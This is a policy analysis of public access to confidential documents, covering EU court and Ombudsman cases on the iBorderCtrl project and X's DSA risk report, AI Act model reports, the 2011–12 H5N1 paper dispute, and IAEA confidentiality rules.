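Breyer appealed to the Court of Justice. He no longer disputed that some of the material was commercially sensitive, and argued only that the public interest should prevail. The Court dismissed his appeal on 7 September 2023 but found two errors in the first judgment. DeBandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, explains the reasoning.

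Breyer first argued that the public had paid for the research. The Court of Justice agreed that EU funding can create a genuine public interest in access, but held that this interest was too general to outweigh the reasons for refusal. Breyer also argued that scientists, journalists and voters needed the documents. The General Court had answered that the duty to disseminate results met this need, and the Court of Justice agreed. The General Court had also said that institutions and member states could ask for information themselves. The Court of Justice rejected this answer because officials who obtain information that way must keep it confidential, so their access does not replace public access.

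The Court held, in effect, that showing documents to the responsible authorities does not satisfy a right that belongs to the public. That finding is useful well beyond this case, because organisations that keep secrets often tell critics that the responsible authorities have seen everything.

The General Court's other error was to rely on the participants' legal obligation to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice said in paragraph 106 of its judgment that such an obligation is no reason to assume that people will comply with it. The obligation therefore cannot justify withholding documents that outsiders would use to check whether the participants complied.

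Neither error changed the result, because both were in additional arguments that the Court considered unnecessary to the General Court's decision. The Court upheld the main argument in paragraph 108, which AI Regulation quotes. It agreed that the public interest Breyer had invoked really concerned "a possible future deployment under real conditions" of systems based on the research, and that publishing the project's results would satisfy that interest.

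Campaigners were disappointed by the outcome but found some of the ruling's principles useful. ARTICLE 19's *EU: Court denies full transparency about emotion recognition* (2023) draws the same three as Breyer. Secrecy can cover only the "tools and technologies" developed in a project, results are not automatically trade secrets, and the public can seek documents while a project is still running. ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression group, nevertheless objected that the Court had postponed public debate until the deployment phase. It wants the public to be able to scrutinise such projects from the start.

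### Can the public wait for the results?

The reasoning in paragraph 108 depends on the published results telling people what they need to know, which was unlikely in this case. The participants would write the publications, and their duty to disseminate results was subject to restrictions, including the protection of commercial interests. They also could not publish error rates they had never measured. A scientific paper might describe how the software works and leave out the ethics adviser's objections.

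Other researchers have had trouble getting information about such projects too. Chiusi's *Automation on the Move* describes an investigation by the group AlgorithmWatch into EU-funded research on automating border security. He had expected the projects' ethics checks and documentation to make answers easy to get, but found otherwise over more than a year of constant contact with REA.

The Court also assumed that research and deployment are separate stages, so people can debate a technology after the research ends and before anyone uses it. But the consortium was already planning during the research to seek changes to the law. If lobbying starts during the research, critics who have to wait for the results join the debate late. The research also involved tests on people, although REA and Breyer disagreed about whether members of the public could take part or only border guards and project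 staff.

There is a good argument for waiting, however. REA told the General Court that researchers might avoid EU projects if outsiders could obtain their confidential work. The judges rejected this argument because the access regulation already requires an institution to weigh legitimate interests before it releases anything. That answers the demand for blanket secrecy, but releasing files too early can still do harm. An early prototype may fail in ways that its designers are about to fix, and critics could quote a preliminary error rate for years. An ethics adviser may write less frankly for publication than for colleagues. Researchers who dislike the publicity could turn to private funding, and the public would then have no right to their files.

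These are better reasons for delaying the release of raw test results than for withholding ethics and legal reports. People who want to object to a project need to know its legal problems before the money is spent. If an ethics report is dated and says what stage the work had reached, the public can also take into account that the system was unfinished.

### When building the system is already dangerous

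The Court's reasoning is most convincing for a technology that is harmless until someone deploys it. A lie detector in a laboratory may affect the people who take part in tests, but it cannot cause a truthful traveller to be pulled aside at the border.

An AI model that can break into computer systems is different because it could put the public at risk before it is released. Someone could steal it, or it could damage outside systems during a badly contained test. Its developer might also use it internally for years, for example to help build more capable models, and never release it. The public would be at risk throughout, but there might be no deployment to debate and no published results to wait for.

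An applicant could therefore use the reasoning in paragraph 108 to argue for disclosure. If the public interest depends on when people are exposed to the risk, and the research itself exposes them, then the interest exists during the research. According to ARTICLE 19, Breyer lost because he relied on general considerations that did not show a "particularly pressing" need for disclosure. Evidence of a specific risk from work already in progress would be much stronger than such considerations. No court has yet ruled on this argument.

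The more convincingly an applicant shows that a project is dangerous, the more easily the institution can refuse access on grounds of public security, an exception that a public interest in disclosure cannot override. Arguing from danger would therefore work best for files that would not help an attacker, such as ethics reports, records of who approved the work, and the reasons they gave for thinking it safe enough to continue.

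Commercial interests would be a weaker reason for a single international developer to withhold documents than they were for the iBorderCtrl consortium. Two of the four harms REA cited would have come from competitors, and such a developer would have no lawful competitors. Companies that supplied it with technology might still have secrets to protect.

Even a clear right to see files during research would be hard to enforce in time. The General Court ruled three years after Breyer's request and more than two years after the research was due to end. His appeal failed in September 2023. If the project kept to its original timetable, the four further years of confidentiality in the grant agreement had just ended by then, and he could have requested the files again. For an AI project whose risks begin during development, it would be safer to set publication dates for the ethics reports and approvals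 before the work starts.

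## X's risk report and the reports AI companies send to the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess each year the harm their services could cause, send the resulting report to the European Commission and later publish it by a set deadline. In September 2023 a journalist asked the Commission for the first such report from X, formerly Twitter. More than two and a half years later, the Commission had still not released any of it.

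The Commission relied on a general presumption against disclosure and did not examine X's risk report individually. The European Ombudsman rejected this approach, mainly because the DSA requires platforms to publish such reports. Developers of the most capable AI models now send the Commission reports on the dangers of their models. EU law does not require them to publish the full versions, so the Commission would probably find these reports easier to withhold than X's.

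### One request, from 2023 to 2026

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must look for risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and reduce those they find. An independent auditor checks their compliance every year. A platform must publish its risk report within three months of receiving the audit report. It may first remove confidential information and anything that would weaken its security, undermine public security or harm users.

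X's report reached the European Commission on 14 September 2023, and the journalist asked for it on 26 September. To protect X's commercial interests, the Commission refused his request on 8 November. The next day he asked it to reconsider, but it did not answer until 20 June 2024, according to the Commission's chronology.

The delay helped the Commission justify its second refusal, which cited the need to protect a formal investigation into X. The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023, partly because of what the risk report contained. If it had answered within the normal 15 working days, there would have been no formal investigation to protect. Late answers are common at this stage. *‘WARNING. Confidential documents. Not to be disclosed to anyone’ (Part 1)* (Leino-Sandberg, 2025) quotes a 2023 Ombudsman finding that the Commission missed 85% of its deadlines for confirmatory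 applications.

The journalist complained to the Ombudsman in September 2024. The Ombudsman's staff read the full report, and on 15 November the Ombudsman told the Commission that a general presumption was unreasonable. On 27 November, the last day the DSA allowed, X published a redacted version. The journalist objected that "key parts" were missing, so the inquiry continued.

The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, dated 3 November 2025, found maladministration. It asked the Commission to examine the report itself, including the passages X had blacked out, and to give specific reasons for anything it still withheld. The Commission declined. The Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) confirmed the finding of maladministration and closed the case on 7 May 2026.

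MLex's *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on ‘rigid’ evidence rules* reports that the Commission has also fined X €120 million under the DSA. In a press release that the Ombudsman quotes, the Commission complained that X had failed to give researchers access to data, "effectively undermining research into several systemic risks". The Commission was right to object, but its own refusal also kept researchers from seeing what X knew about those risks.

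### When the courts accept a presumption

Institutions must normally examine each document before they refuse access to it. The EU courts have made exceptions for certain kinds of file, and the Ombudsman's recommendation lists four examples:

- State aid files, about subsidies that governments give to companies (2010).
- Merger files, including what the merging companies tell the Commission (2012).
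- Infringement files, about member states that the Commission suspects of breaking EU law, before any case reaches court (2013).
- Files on current investigations by OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office (2021).

The law governing each of these procedures gives the wider public no right to see the Commission's file and requires officials to keep it confidential. Those limits would be pointless if anyone could get the file through an access request, so the courts presume that disclosure would harm the investigation and, in some of these procedures, commercial interests.

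An applicant can try to rebut the presumption. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Tenth Chamber)* (2025), which concerned state aid files on tax agreements, calls it "not irrebuttable". But the company that brought the case lost, and rebuttal is difficult for applicants who have not seen the documents. Applicants can also argue that the public interest in disclosure should prevail, but general arguments are not enough, as Breyer found in the iBorderCtrl case.

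The courts still apply these presumptions. On 6 May 2026, the day before the Ombudsman closed the X case, the General Court ruled against a Slovak insurer that wanted documents about an ongoing investigation into an alleged breach of EU law. MLex's *Novis Insurance loses appeal against EU Commission over documents access* (2026) reports that the court accepted a general presumption for those documents.

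Leino-Sandberg objects that presumptions put a large part of the Commission's main activities out of public reach. The 2025 figures in the European Commission's annual report are consistent with this concern, though they count presumptions and individual refusals together. The exception for inspections, investigations and audits made up 8.0% of the exceptions used at the initial stage, but 21.5% of those used after a confirmatory application, in which the applicant asks the Commission to reconsider.

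### The argument by analogy

No court had accepted a presumption for DSA files, so the Commission argued that they resemble competition files. Under both sets of rules, it can demand information, interview people, inspect premises and impose fines. The DSA lets the parties to a case see the file, under conditions, but gives outsiders no such right. It also binds officials to professional secrecy. The Commission said that X's report had become part of such an investigation file, and that releasing it would invite interference from outsiders and make platforms and informants less willing to cooperate.

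The Commission may have taken the comparison too far. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the Commission said in its second refusal that its DSA investigation was meant to ensure "contestable and fair markets in the digital sector". Those words come from the title of a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which is about competition. The DSA is mainly about safety and fundamental rights online, as the Commission wrote in a later reply.

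The Ombudsman's main answer was that the DSA required X to publish the report by a fixed deadline, whether or not the Commission was investigating. The lawmakers must therefore have thought that publication and enforcement were compatible. Because X had to publish the report, it could expect confidentiality only for the sensitive parts.

The European Ombudsman added that a presumption against disclosure could keep reports from the public for years. Platforms report every year, often on similar risks, while an investigation may cover only a few of those risks. If each new report were added to the file of an ongoing investigation, the public could lose access to information on many risks because the Commission was investigating two or three.

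This is a convincing argument against refusing the whole report without reading it, but it is less convincing on timing. The DSA gives a platform several months to prepare a public version, and X still had time left in June 2024. The Commission argued that releasing the report early would take away X's right to decide on redactions first. The Ombudsman replied that the Commission could have consulted X, and that the DSA does not prevent a platform from publishing early. After examining the report, the Commission might still have found good reasons to withhold much of it.

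### Who checks the redactions?

The Commission's later arguments were weaker. It warned that if it consulted X and got no reply, it would have to decide for itself which passages could harm the platform's security or its users. The Ombudsman answered that, by this reasoning, the Commission could never release a document written by a third party. The Commission's own rules of December 2024 also require it to make that decision when a third party does not reply in time.

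The Commission also argued that wanting to understand a platform's risks, or to check whether the platform obeys the law, is a private interest, and that it does not become a public interest because many people share it. This mattered because only a public interest can override the exceptions for commercial interests and investigations.

The European Ombudsman disagreed, pointing out that these services can enable identity theft, sexual violence and violations of children's rights, which are problems for society as a whole. She also wrote that because AI tools are developing fast, the public has a growing interest in timely information about such risks.

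The Ombudsman has the better argument on whether the interest is public, but that might not have been enough for the journalist to win in court. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber)* (2026), in a case about TikTok, treated other companies' interest in knowing the Commission's reasoning as private. It accepted that transparency and sound administration are public interests, but found the applicant's arguments too general to override a refusal, and noted that openness carries less weight in administrative procedures than in lawmaking. The journalist had a more specific argument, because some public bodies in Europe were deciding whether to stop using X and the report could have helped them decide.

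After X published its redacted version of the report, the Commission referred people to it and said that it had "not contested" what X had removed. The Commission had earlier told the Ombudsman that it assesses platforms' redactions and the reasons given for them. But it did not share its assessment of X's redactions, so neither the journalist nor the Ombudsman could review it. X therefore chose what the public could see. The Ombudsman's staff had seen the whole report, but the Ombudsman could only recommend that the Commission reconsider.

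### The Commission writes its presumptions down

During the dispute, the Commission adopted new rules of procedure, dated 4 December 2024 (European Commission, 2024). Their annex lists eleven kinds of document that the Commission presumes it should not release. Some items, such as state aid files, follow court rulings. Others include all opinions of the Commission's lawyers and files on ongoing authorisations.

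The item on competition also covers procedures under the DMA and the DSA, and "comparable administrative procedures". The list is not exhaustive. An applicant gets access to a listed document only by showing an overriding public interest. Where the list protects ongoing proceedings, the presumption lasts until the final decision is no longer open to challenge in an EU or national court, which may take years.

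The European Commission says it revised the rules to make its access policy clearer, more predictable and more consistent, and a published list does tell applicants what to expect. But Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* reports that an internal Commission note described the list as codifying existing case law, although no judgment had established a presumption for the DMA or the DSA. The group also cites internal guidance under which the Commission refuses some files without assessing them individually, even where the courts have "not (yet)" accepted a presumption.

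The Commission adopted the new rules three weeks after the hearing in the case over its president's text messages with the head of Pfizer, and five months before it lost that case. Privacy International presents the rules partly as a response to the defeat, which the order of events does not support, but they do affect similar records. Text messaging apps on official phones must follow security recommendations on automatically deleting messages, and staff may not normally use them for important information of lasting value. Unregistered emails disappear after six months. A record that staff wrongly treat as unimportant could be gone long before a dispute like the one over X's report ends.

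The Commission cannot change the access regulation by writing rules for itself. The General Court held in *Nouwen v Council* in 2025 that an institution's duties cannot depend on the content of its own acts. If the regulation requires an individual examination, the December 2024 list does not remove that duty.

Two legal challenges to the rules may settle some of these questions:

- **De Capitani and others.** Agence Europe reports that this case contests the idea that only registered documents count as documents.
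- **ClientEarth.** This environmental group asked the Commission to review the rules and went to court on 22 September 2025, as reported in Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025).

ClientEarth's *Request for Internal Review under Title IV of the Aarhus Regulation* objects to the presumptions for legal opinions and authorisations, and to how long presumptions last. It does not directly contest the item covering the DSA and comparable procedures, because it concerns environmental information. A win for ClientEarth could therefore shorten the presumption for platform reports without removing it. The courts decided neither case in 2025, and no later ruling is known. The Ombudsman has declined to take a position on the rules until the courts decide.

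The General Court left the question open in the TikTok case. Edward Batchelor, a lawyer for TikTok's owner ByteDance, had asked for internal Commission documents about its decision to regulate the company under the DMA. The Commission relied on a general presumption, by analogy with competition cases, and on the need to protect court proceedings. In February 2026 the judges accepted the second ground and did not examine the exception for investigations, so they neither approved nor rejected a presumption for the new digital laws.

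### What AI developers send to the AI Office

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the developers. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

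The Act leaves most of the details to a code of practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. A signatory writes a safety framework setting out how it will judge and manage risks. For each model, it also writes a model report, which describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it, which safeguards it has, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable.

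| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | The full text, except where national security law forbids it | A summary of results and safeguards, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Serious incident report | The report and later updates | Nothing, as a rule |
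| Technical documentation | The documents, on request | A separate summary of the training data |

Developers may leave sensitive commercial information out of the public summaries, along with anything that would weaken their safeguards. A full model report is likely to combine hazard details, such as the tasks on which a model gave dangerous help, with capability findings and governance records, such as the reasons for releasing the model. A summary can give the main finding without most of the evidence or reasoning.

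Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep the information it obtains confidential, in particular to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. The articles on general-purpose models apply this duty to the documents that developers submit. The Act requires the Commission to adopt procedural rules for cases that could end in a fine, and an implementing regulation has been in force since August 2026. In the X case, the Commission cited the DSA's equivalent to argue that outsiders have no right to the file.

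### Would a model report be easier to withhold?

No request for a model report is known to have reached the Ombudsman or the EU courts by December 2026. The following analysis is therefore an inference from the X case and the text of the two laws, and a court might disagree.

The Ombudsman's main argument is much weaker for AI. She could argue that X's report was a public document that X had not yet published, and X could not expect secrecy because the law required publication. A full model report is confidential, and the developer publishes a separate, shorter document. The developer can defend this secrecy by citing Article 78 and a code that calls for publishing only a summary. Model reports are therefore more like the papers that companies submit in merger cases, for which the courts accept a presumption against disclosure.

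The Commission could also use its own rules. The list of December 2024 does not name the AI Act, although the Act was already in force, but the Commission could describe the AI Office's supervision as a "comparable administrative procedure". It could rely on similar facts: powers to demand documents and impose fines, a duty of confidentiality, and companies with valuable secrets.

The argument that disclosure discourages cooperation is also stronger for AI. The Commission said platforms would become less open if it released their reports, and the Ombudsman replied that the law obliges them to cooperate and that the Commission can fine them. AI developers also have binding duties, but they provide much of the detail in a model report under the voluntary code. A developer that feared disclosure could leave the code or write more guarded reports, and the AI Office would then know less about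 dangerous models.

Still, an applicant would have several good arguments. The general rule is to examine each document, and the courts have not accepted an exception for the AI Act. The DSA also has a confidentiality duty, and the Ombudsman held that neither the DSA nor the access regulation prevails over the other. The same is probably true of the AI Act, in which case Article 78 alone does not justify a refusal. The article's emphasis on trade secrets and security also suggests that parts of a report are not sensitive. For example, a developer could hardly object to the release of sentences it has already published in its summary.

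The applicant could also point out that developers submit model reports routinely, whether or not the AI Office suspects a breach. The presumptions in the Ombudsman's list protect particular cases, such as a proposed merger or a suspected fraud. The Commission would probably reject this distinction, because it claimed that X's report was confidential from the moment it arrived, before any decision to investigate. The journalist said the Commission had also refused two similar requests where it had not opened a formal investigation.

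If the Commission relied on a presumption based on commercial interests or investigations, an applicant could still argue that the public interest favours disclosure. The Ombudsman's comments about fast-moving AI tools would support that argument, especially if the applicant could name a specific danger and explain who would use the information. For the most dangerous pages, however, the Commission could cite the absolute exception for public security without needing a presumption.

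### Asking for less than the full report

An applicant might do better to ask for the AI Office's own records, such as its letters about missing tests or its assessment of whether a company's public summary is adequate. The case for secrecy is weaker for these because they are mostly governance records. Even a refusal could be informative, because the rules of December 2024 require the Commission to list the categories of documents it is withholding, unless the list itself would harm a protected interest. An applicant might learn from the list that the AI Office had questioned a developer's safety claims, without learning what it asked.

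In the TikTok case, the EU General Court let the Commission withhold all fifteen documents it had found, including minutes of internal meetings, because ByteDance was challenging the decision they concerned in court and releasing them could have weakened the Commission's defence. If an AI developer sued over a fine, the Commission could use the same argument to withhold records of its internal discussions of that developer's model until the case was over.

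A more reliable solution would be to amend the AI Act to require developers to publish the model report itself by a fixed date, with only the sensitive passages removed. That would give applicants the argument the Ombudsman used against the Commission. But X met its publication deadline and still decided which parts of its report the public could read, so the law would also need to let someone independent of both the company and the Commission overrule a redaction.

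## The 2011–12 dispute over publishing two bird flu papers

In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two scientific journals publish papers on bird flu without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Selected scientists who could use those details would receive the full versions, whereas X only blacked out parts of its risk report. The plan failed within four months, partly because nobody had found a way to run it.

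### How the papers reached a biosecurity board

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. It had killed about 60% of people known to have caught it, although Holtcamp (2012) notes in *One Study, Two Paths* that this rate is disputed because the count leaves out people who never saw a doctor. Until 2011, scientists did not know whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. Two groups then showed that modified versions could spread this way between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread in people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his group's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

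White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the US health department, which asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, recounts this in *H5N1*. Most of the board's voting members were scientists from outside government. They had security clearance and could read both papers in full, but the board had no legal authority over publication, as Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

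The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the main conclusions but leave out the methods and other details needed for replication. It had never given such advice before. In 2005 it had reviewed papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic virus and supported open publication.

The board was trying to keep the hazardous details secret, because the capability finding was already public. Fouchier had announced his result at a conference and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

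Both journals would consider redacting the papers if responsible researchers could still get the details. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) reports that *Science* wanted a "written, transparent plan" from the government for giving them access. CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, and its director, Michael Osterholm, sat on the board. Fouchier's team disagreed with the advice but "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, paused this kind of experiment for 60 days so that governments and scientists could discuss what to do.

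### The WHO meeting in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts together on 16 and 17 February 2012. According to CIDRAP's *FLU NEWS SCAN* (2012), the participants included Fouchier and Kawaoka, editors from both journals, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded the studies. Others included the US board's acting chair, Paul Keim, the heads of flu laboratories that work with WHO, health officials from Indonesia, Vietnam and China, and a South African specialist in ethics and law.

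The group preferred to publish both papers in full, but only after a plan was in place for explaining the research to the public and laboratory safety and security had been reviewed. It also extended the pause on experiments. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reprints its conclusions. The group rejected redaction for these two papers because national and international laws would make it hard to set up a system for sharing the withheld details quickly, and it considered the public health need urgent. It accepted that the world might need such a system later.

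These reasons are hard to reconcile, because the group thought the matter too urgent to wait for an access system but also postponed full publication. Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official who led the meeting, hoped the delay would last only "a matter of months". The journals could have published redacted versions in the meantime.

There was, however, a real legal obstacle to sharing the redacted details. Export-control laws restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and knowledge to other countries. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* reports that withholding information for security reasons triggers these laws, which would have made sharing it impossible. The journals could therefore publish the details worldwide more easily than the US government could send them to a flu laboratory in Vietnam.

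Fukuda told reporters after the meeting that Keim and Fauci did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). The written conclusions do not mention their dissent.

### The board reverses its advice

The US board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March. It read revised versions of both papers, questioned the researchers, and received a classified security briefing and unpublished data on the virus. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air.

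The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons:

| Question about Fouchier's paper | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse it soon? | Probably not, as written | Yes |
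| Would it help health officials? | It could improve surveillance and vaccine planning | Probably not soon, because existing surveillance could not detect such a virus in time |
| What about international cooperation? | Other countries might cooperate less if the US seemed to be hiding health information | Cooperation is essential, but publication would bring few benefits in the near term |

The minority had the better argument about the near-term benefits of publishing. A spokesman for Kawaoka's university argued that similar changes were happening in nature and that people tracking the virus needed to know which ones to look for. But knowing this is of little use to a country that tests few birds. Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that the data would not fundamentally change surveillance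 without major new resources. He also complained that nobody had presented data to the board on whether the findings would help develop vaccines or drugs.

The disagreement about misuse is harder to judge. Members who had read the same paper and heard the same briefing reached opposite conclusions about whether the paper would help an attacker. NSABB acknowledged in *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), written that November, that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

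The reversal had a practical reason as well as a lower estimate of the danger. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that redaction could not work because there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to those who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". CTV News reports that one member said the board would have preferred to keep its original recommendation. The official findings call for an access system for future cases, but they do not say that the lack of one contributed to the reversal.

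The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

Before the March meeting, the Dutch government required Fouchier to get a licence under European export-control law before sending his revised paper abroad. He disputed that the law should apply to scientific papers but applied anyway, and the government granted the licence in April. The Dutch government was the only authority in the dispute that claimed a legal power to stop publication.

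### Could anyone have contained the details?

Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, thought the studies should never have been done. But according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, he saw little point in restricting the papers, because many flu researchers had already seen them. He thought making the laboratories safe was more urgent.

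Keim agreed that the details would get out eventually, as those of nuclear bombs had. He wanted to delay that to allow time for work on vaccines and drugs. This is reasonable because a paper that some flu specialists have read is still much harder for an attacker to find than one in a journal. But a delay helps only if someone uses it to prepare, and the board had no power to make anyone do so.

Keeping one paper secret also does little to stop later papers. Osterholm wrote that Fouchier had described a further result at the March meeting that was not in his manuscript, and he asked how the board would treat a paper on it. Laboratories in other countries could also do similar work. Ron Atlas, a biologist at the University of Louisville, pointed out that the United States can classify only American research.

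### Who decided, and who could check their reasoning?

Formally, the researchers and journals decided whether to publish, because the board and WHO could only advise. Ehrlich calls editors the arbiters "by default". This arrangement is uncomfortable because a journal gains prestige from publishing a famous paper, and its editors may have no access to intelligence about who might misuse it.

The WHO group was not independent. According to an announcement reprinted in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO* (2012), WHO invited people with "direct involvement or knowledge" of the studies. IP-Watch's *WHO Group Keeps Lid on Bird Flu Lab Results* (2012) described the participants as interested parties, including the researchers, their funders and journals that wanted to profit from the papers. WHO also had a stake. It had recently brokered an agreement for countries to share flu viruses and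 the benefits of research on them, and it had warned in December that the new research could undermine that agreement. Countries that had supplied viruses had reason to object if the United States controlled the results.

This choice of participants was reasonable because WHO intended the meeting to clarify the facts, and the people who had done the experiments knew them best. Fukuda called the meeting a first step. But the group also recommended publication, which required a judgment about how much risk the public should bear. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, called this "a values question for society" and not one for experts with "a horse in the race". In May 2012 WHO was still planning a wider consultation with security specialists and the public, according to KFF, a US health policy organisation.

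The March meeting of the US board drew similar criticism. In a leaked letter, Osterholm wrote that NIH officials had designed a "one-sided" agenda that led to the meeting's outcome. The experts who told the board how hard the experiments would be to copy did the same kind of research themselves, and he thought the security briefing was nearly useless. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes the letter, though Osterholm was CIDRAP's director.

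Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, rejected the charge, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She replied that the board itself consisted of impartial experts, that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda, and that many members had found the briefing "thorough and helpful".

An outsider can't tell who was right about the briefing, because it was classified. But NIH had a conflict of interest, whatever its officials intended, because it had funded the studies and organised the meeting that reviewed them. Ehrlich, who voted with the minority, later proposed replacing the board with an independent commission that would have its own staff and budget and would limit the funder's part in discussions.

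Some supporters of publication complained instead that the danger had been exaggerated. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said people had "whipped up" a "great scare" among the public. The public had no good way to judge whether the danger was exaggerated. Fouchier had first described an extremely dangerous virus and later said that it was not highly lethal when ferrets caught it through the air, and other scientists could not compare these statements with the data while his paper remained unpublished.

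Ehrlich thinks the secrecy was necessary but harmful. Leaks and mistaken reports damaged the board's credibility, and its members could not correct them without breaking their promise of confidentiality. But the board published its vote and the minority's reasons, so outsiders could see what the members disagreed about without learning the details of the experiments. Once the papers appeared, other scientists could check the claims about the virus, but by then nobody could reverse the decision to publish.

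### What selective access would have required

Both sides of the US board wanted a way to share sensitive research with people who had a legitimate need for it. Patterson wrote in April 2012 that the government was still trying to develop one, but CIDRAP noted in its report on her letter that discussions after the board's first recommendation had concluded that this could not be done quickly, "if at all". In November the board reported that no such system existed for this kind of research. Officials could only publish a finding or severely restrict it, for example by classifying it.

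A system that restricts access to sensitive details needs somebody to choose the recipients. The people with the best claim to the flu details included health officials in countries where the virus was spreading. If the US government had drawn up the list, a country it left out could have accused it of hoarding health information. WHO might have seemed fairer, but it would have needed governments' help to investigate applicants.

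Somebody must also verify each applicant's identity and employer, check that they can keep a file secure, and answer for leaks. If fifty laboratories hold the same document and it appears online, the organisation that approved them needs a way to find the source and the power to punish it. These duties bring a lot of blame and little credit, which may explain why no agency volunteered. They also get harder as the number of approved recipients grows, and flu surveillance requires many recipients.

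The US government put more effort into screening experiments before funding them. Epstein describes the mandatory conditions that the health department adopted in February 2013 for funding similar H5N1 research. One was that the researchers expected to share their information broadly, so a project whose results would have to stay secret could not qualify. This avoids the problem of choosing who may receive secret results, but it depends on predicting the results, and the rules did not cover privately funded work.

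The flu papers differ from many AI cases because the same details were useful to both health officials and attackers. Leaving out those details to protect the public from attackers also withheld them from health officials. An AI developer can often separate what helps officials from what helps attackers. It can publish the results of a dangerous capability test while withholding the model's weights. It can also let people use the model over the internet without giving them a copy, and cut off those who misuse it, whereas a journal cannot take back details from people who have already read them.

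The flu case is a closer match for AI when defenders need the hazardous details themselves. If a model finds a flaw in hospital software, the software's maker needs an exact description to repair it, and an attacker could use the same description to break in. The maker is the obvious first recipient, but choosing who receives the description gets harder if thousands of hospitals need it before a repair is ready.

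Withholding the weights also makes the published test results harder to check. Other scientists cannot repeat a test on a model they cannot use, just as they could not have repeated the flu experiments from redacted papers. Someone with access to the model and no stake in the result would have to confirm it.

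## The IAEA and the OPCW: inspectors whose evidence is confidential

Weapons inspectors, who visit secret sites and report on them to others, are probably the best-known cleared reviewers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and calls this work safeguards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states obey the treaty banning chemical weapons. States let both bodies in partly because the inspectors promise to keep what they learn confidential.

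Outsiders who cannot visit a uranium store therefore have to judge the inspectors who have, usually without seeing the inspectors' evidence. Outsiders have argued most about such evidence in two cases, Iran's nuclear programme and a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. They had some other sources of information, including satellite images, videos, and governments eager to prove each other wrong.

### What the IAEA promises

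Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work. Most safeguards agreements between states and the IAEA follow a standard text, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. Its paragraph 5 requires the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect secrets, and bars it from giving information from its safeguards work to any state, organisation or person.

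There are two exceptions. The IAEA may give specific information to its 35-state Board of Governors and to staff who need it, but only as far as the work requires. It may also publish summarised information on nuclear material if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

Iran quotes its own version of these rules in a letter that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Under that version, the IAEA may ask Iran only for the minimum information it needs. If Iran considers a facility's design especially sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to examine the plans in Iran and leave them there. According to the letter, a state can also ask the IAEA to classify a document as confidential, and the IAEA may not then declassify it without that state's consent. This resembles the originator consent rule that defeated Sison, except that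 the inspected state holds the veto.

### Who reads the results

The IAEA reports on its inspections at several levels of detail:

| Document | Who may read all of it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection records and states' declarations | IAEA staff who need them | Only what later reports include |
| Annual Safeguards Implementation Report | Member states | A Safeguards Statement with a short background section and summary |
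| Regular reports on Iran | Member states and the UN Security Council | The full text, if the Board releases it |

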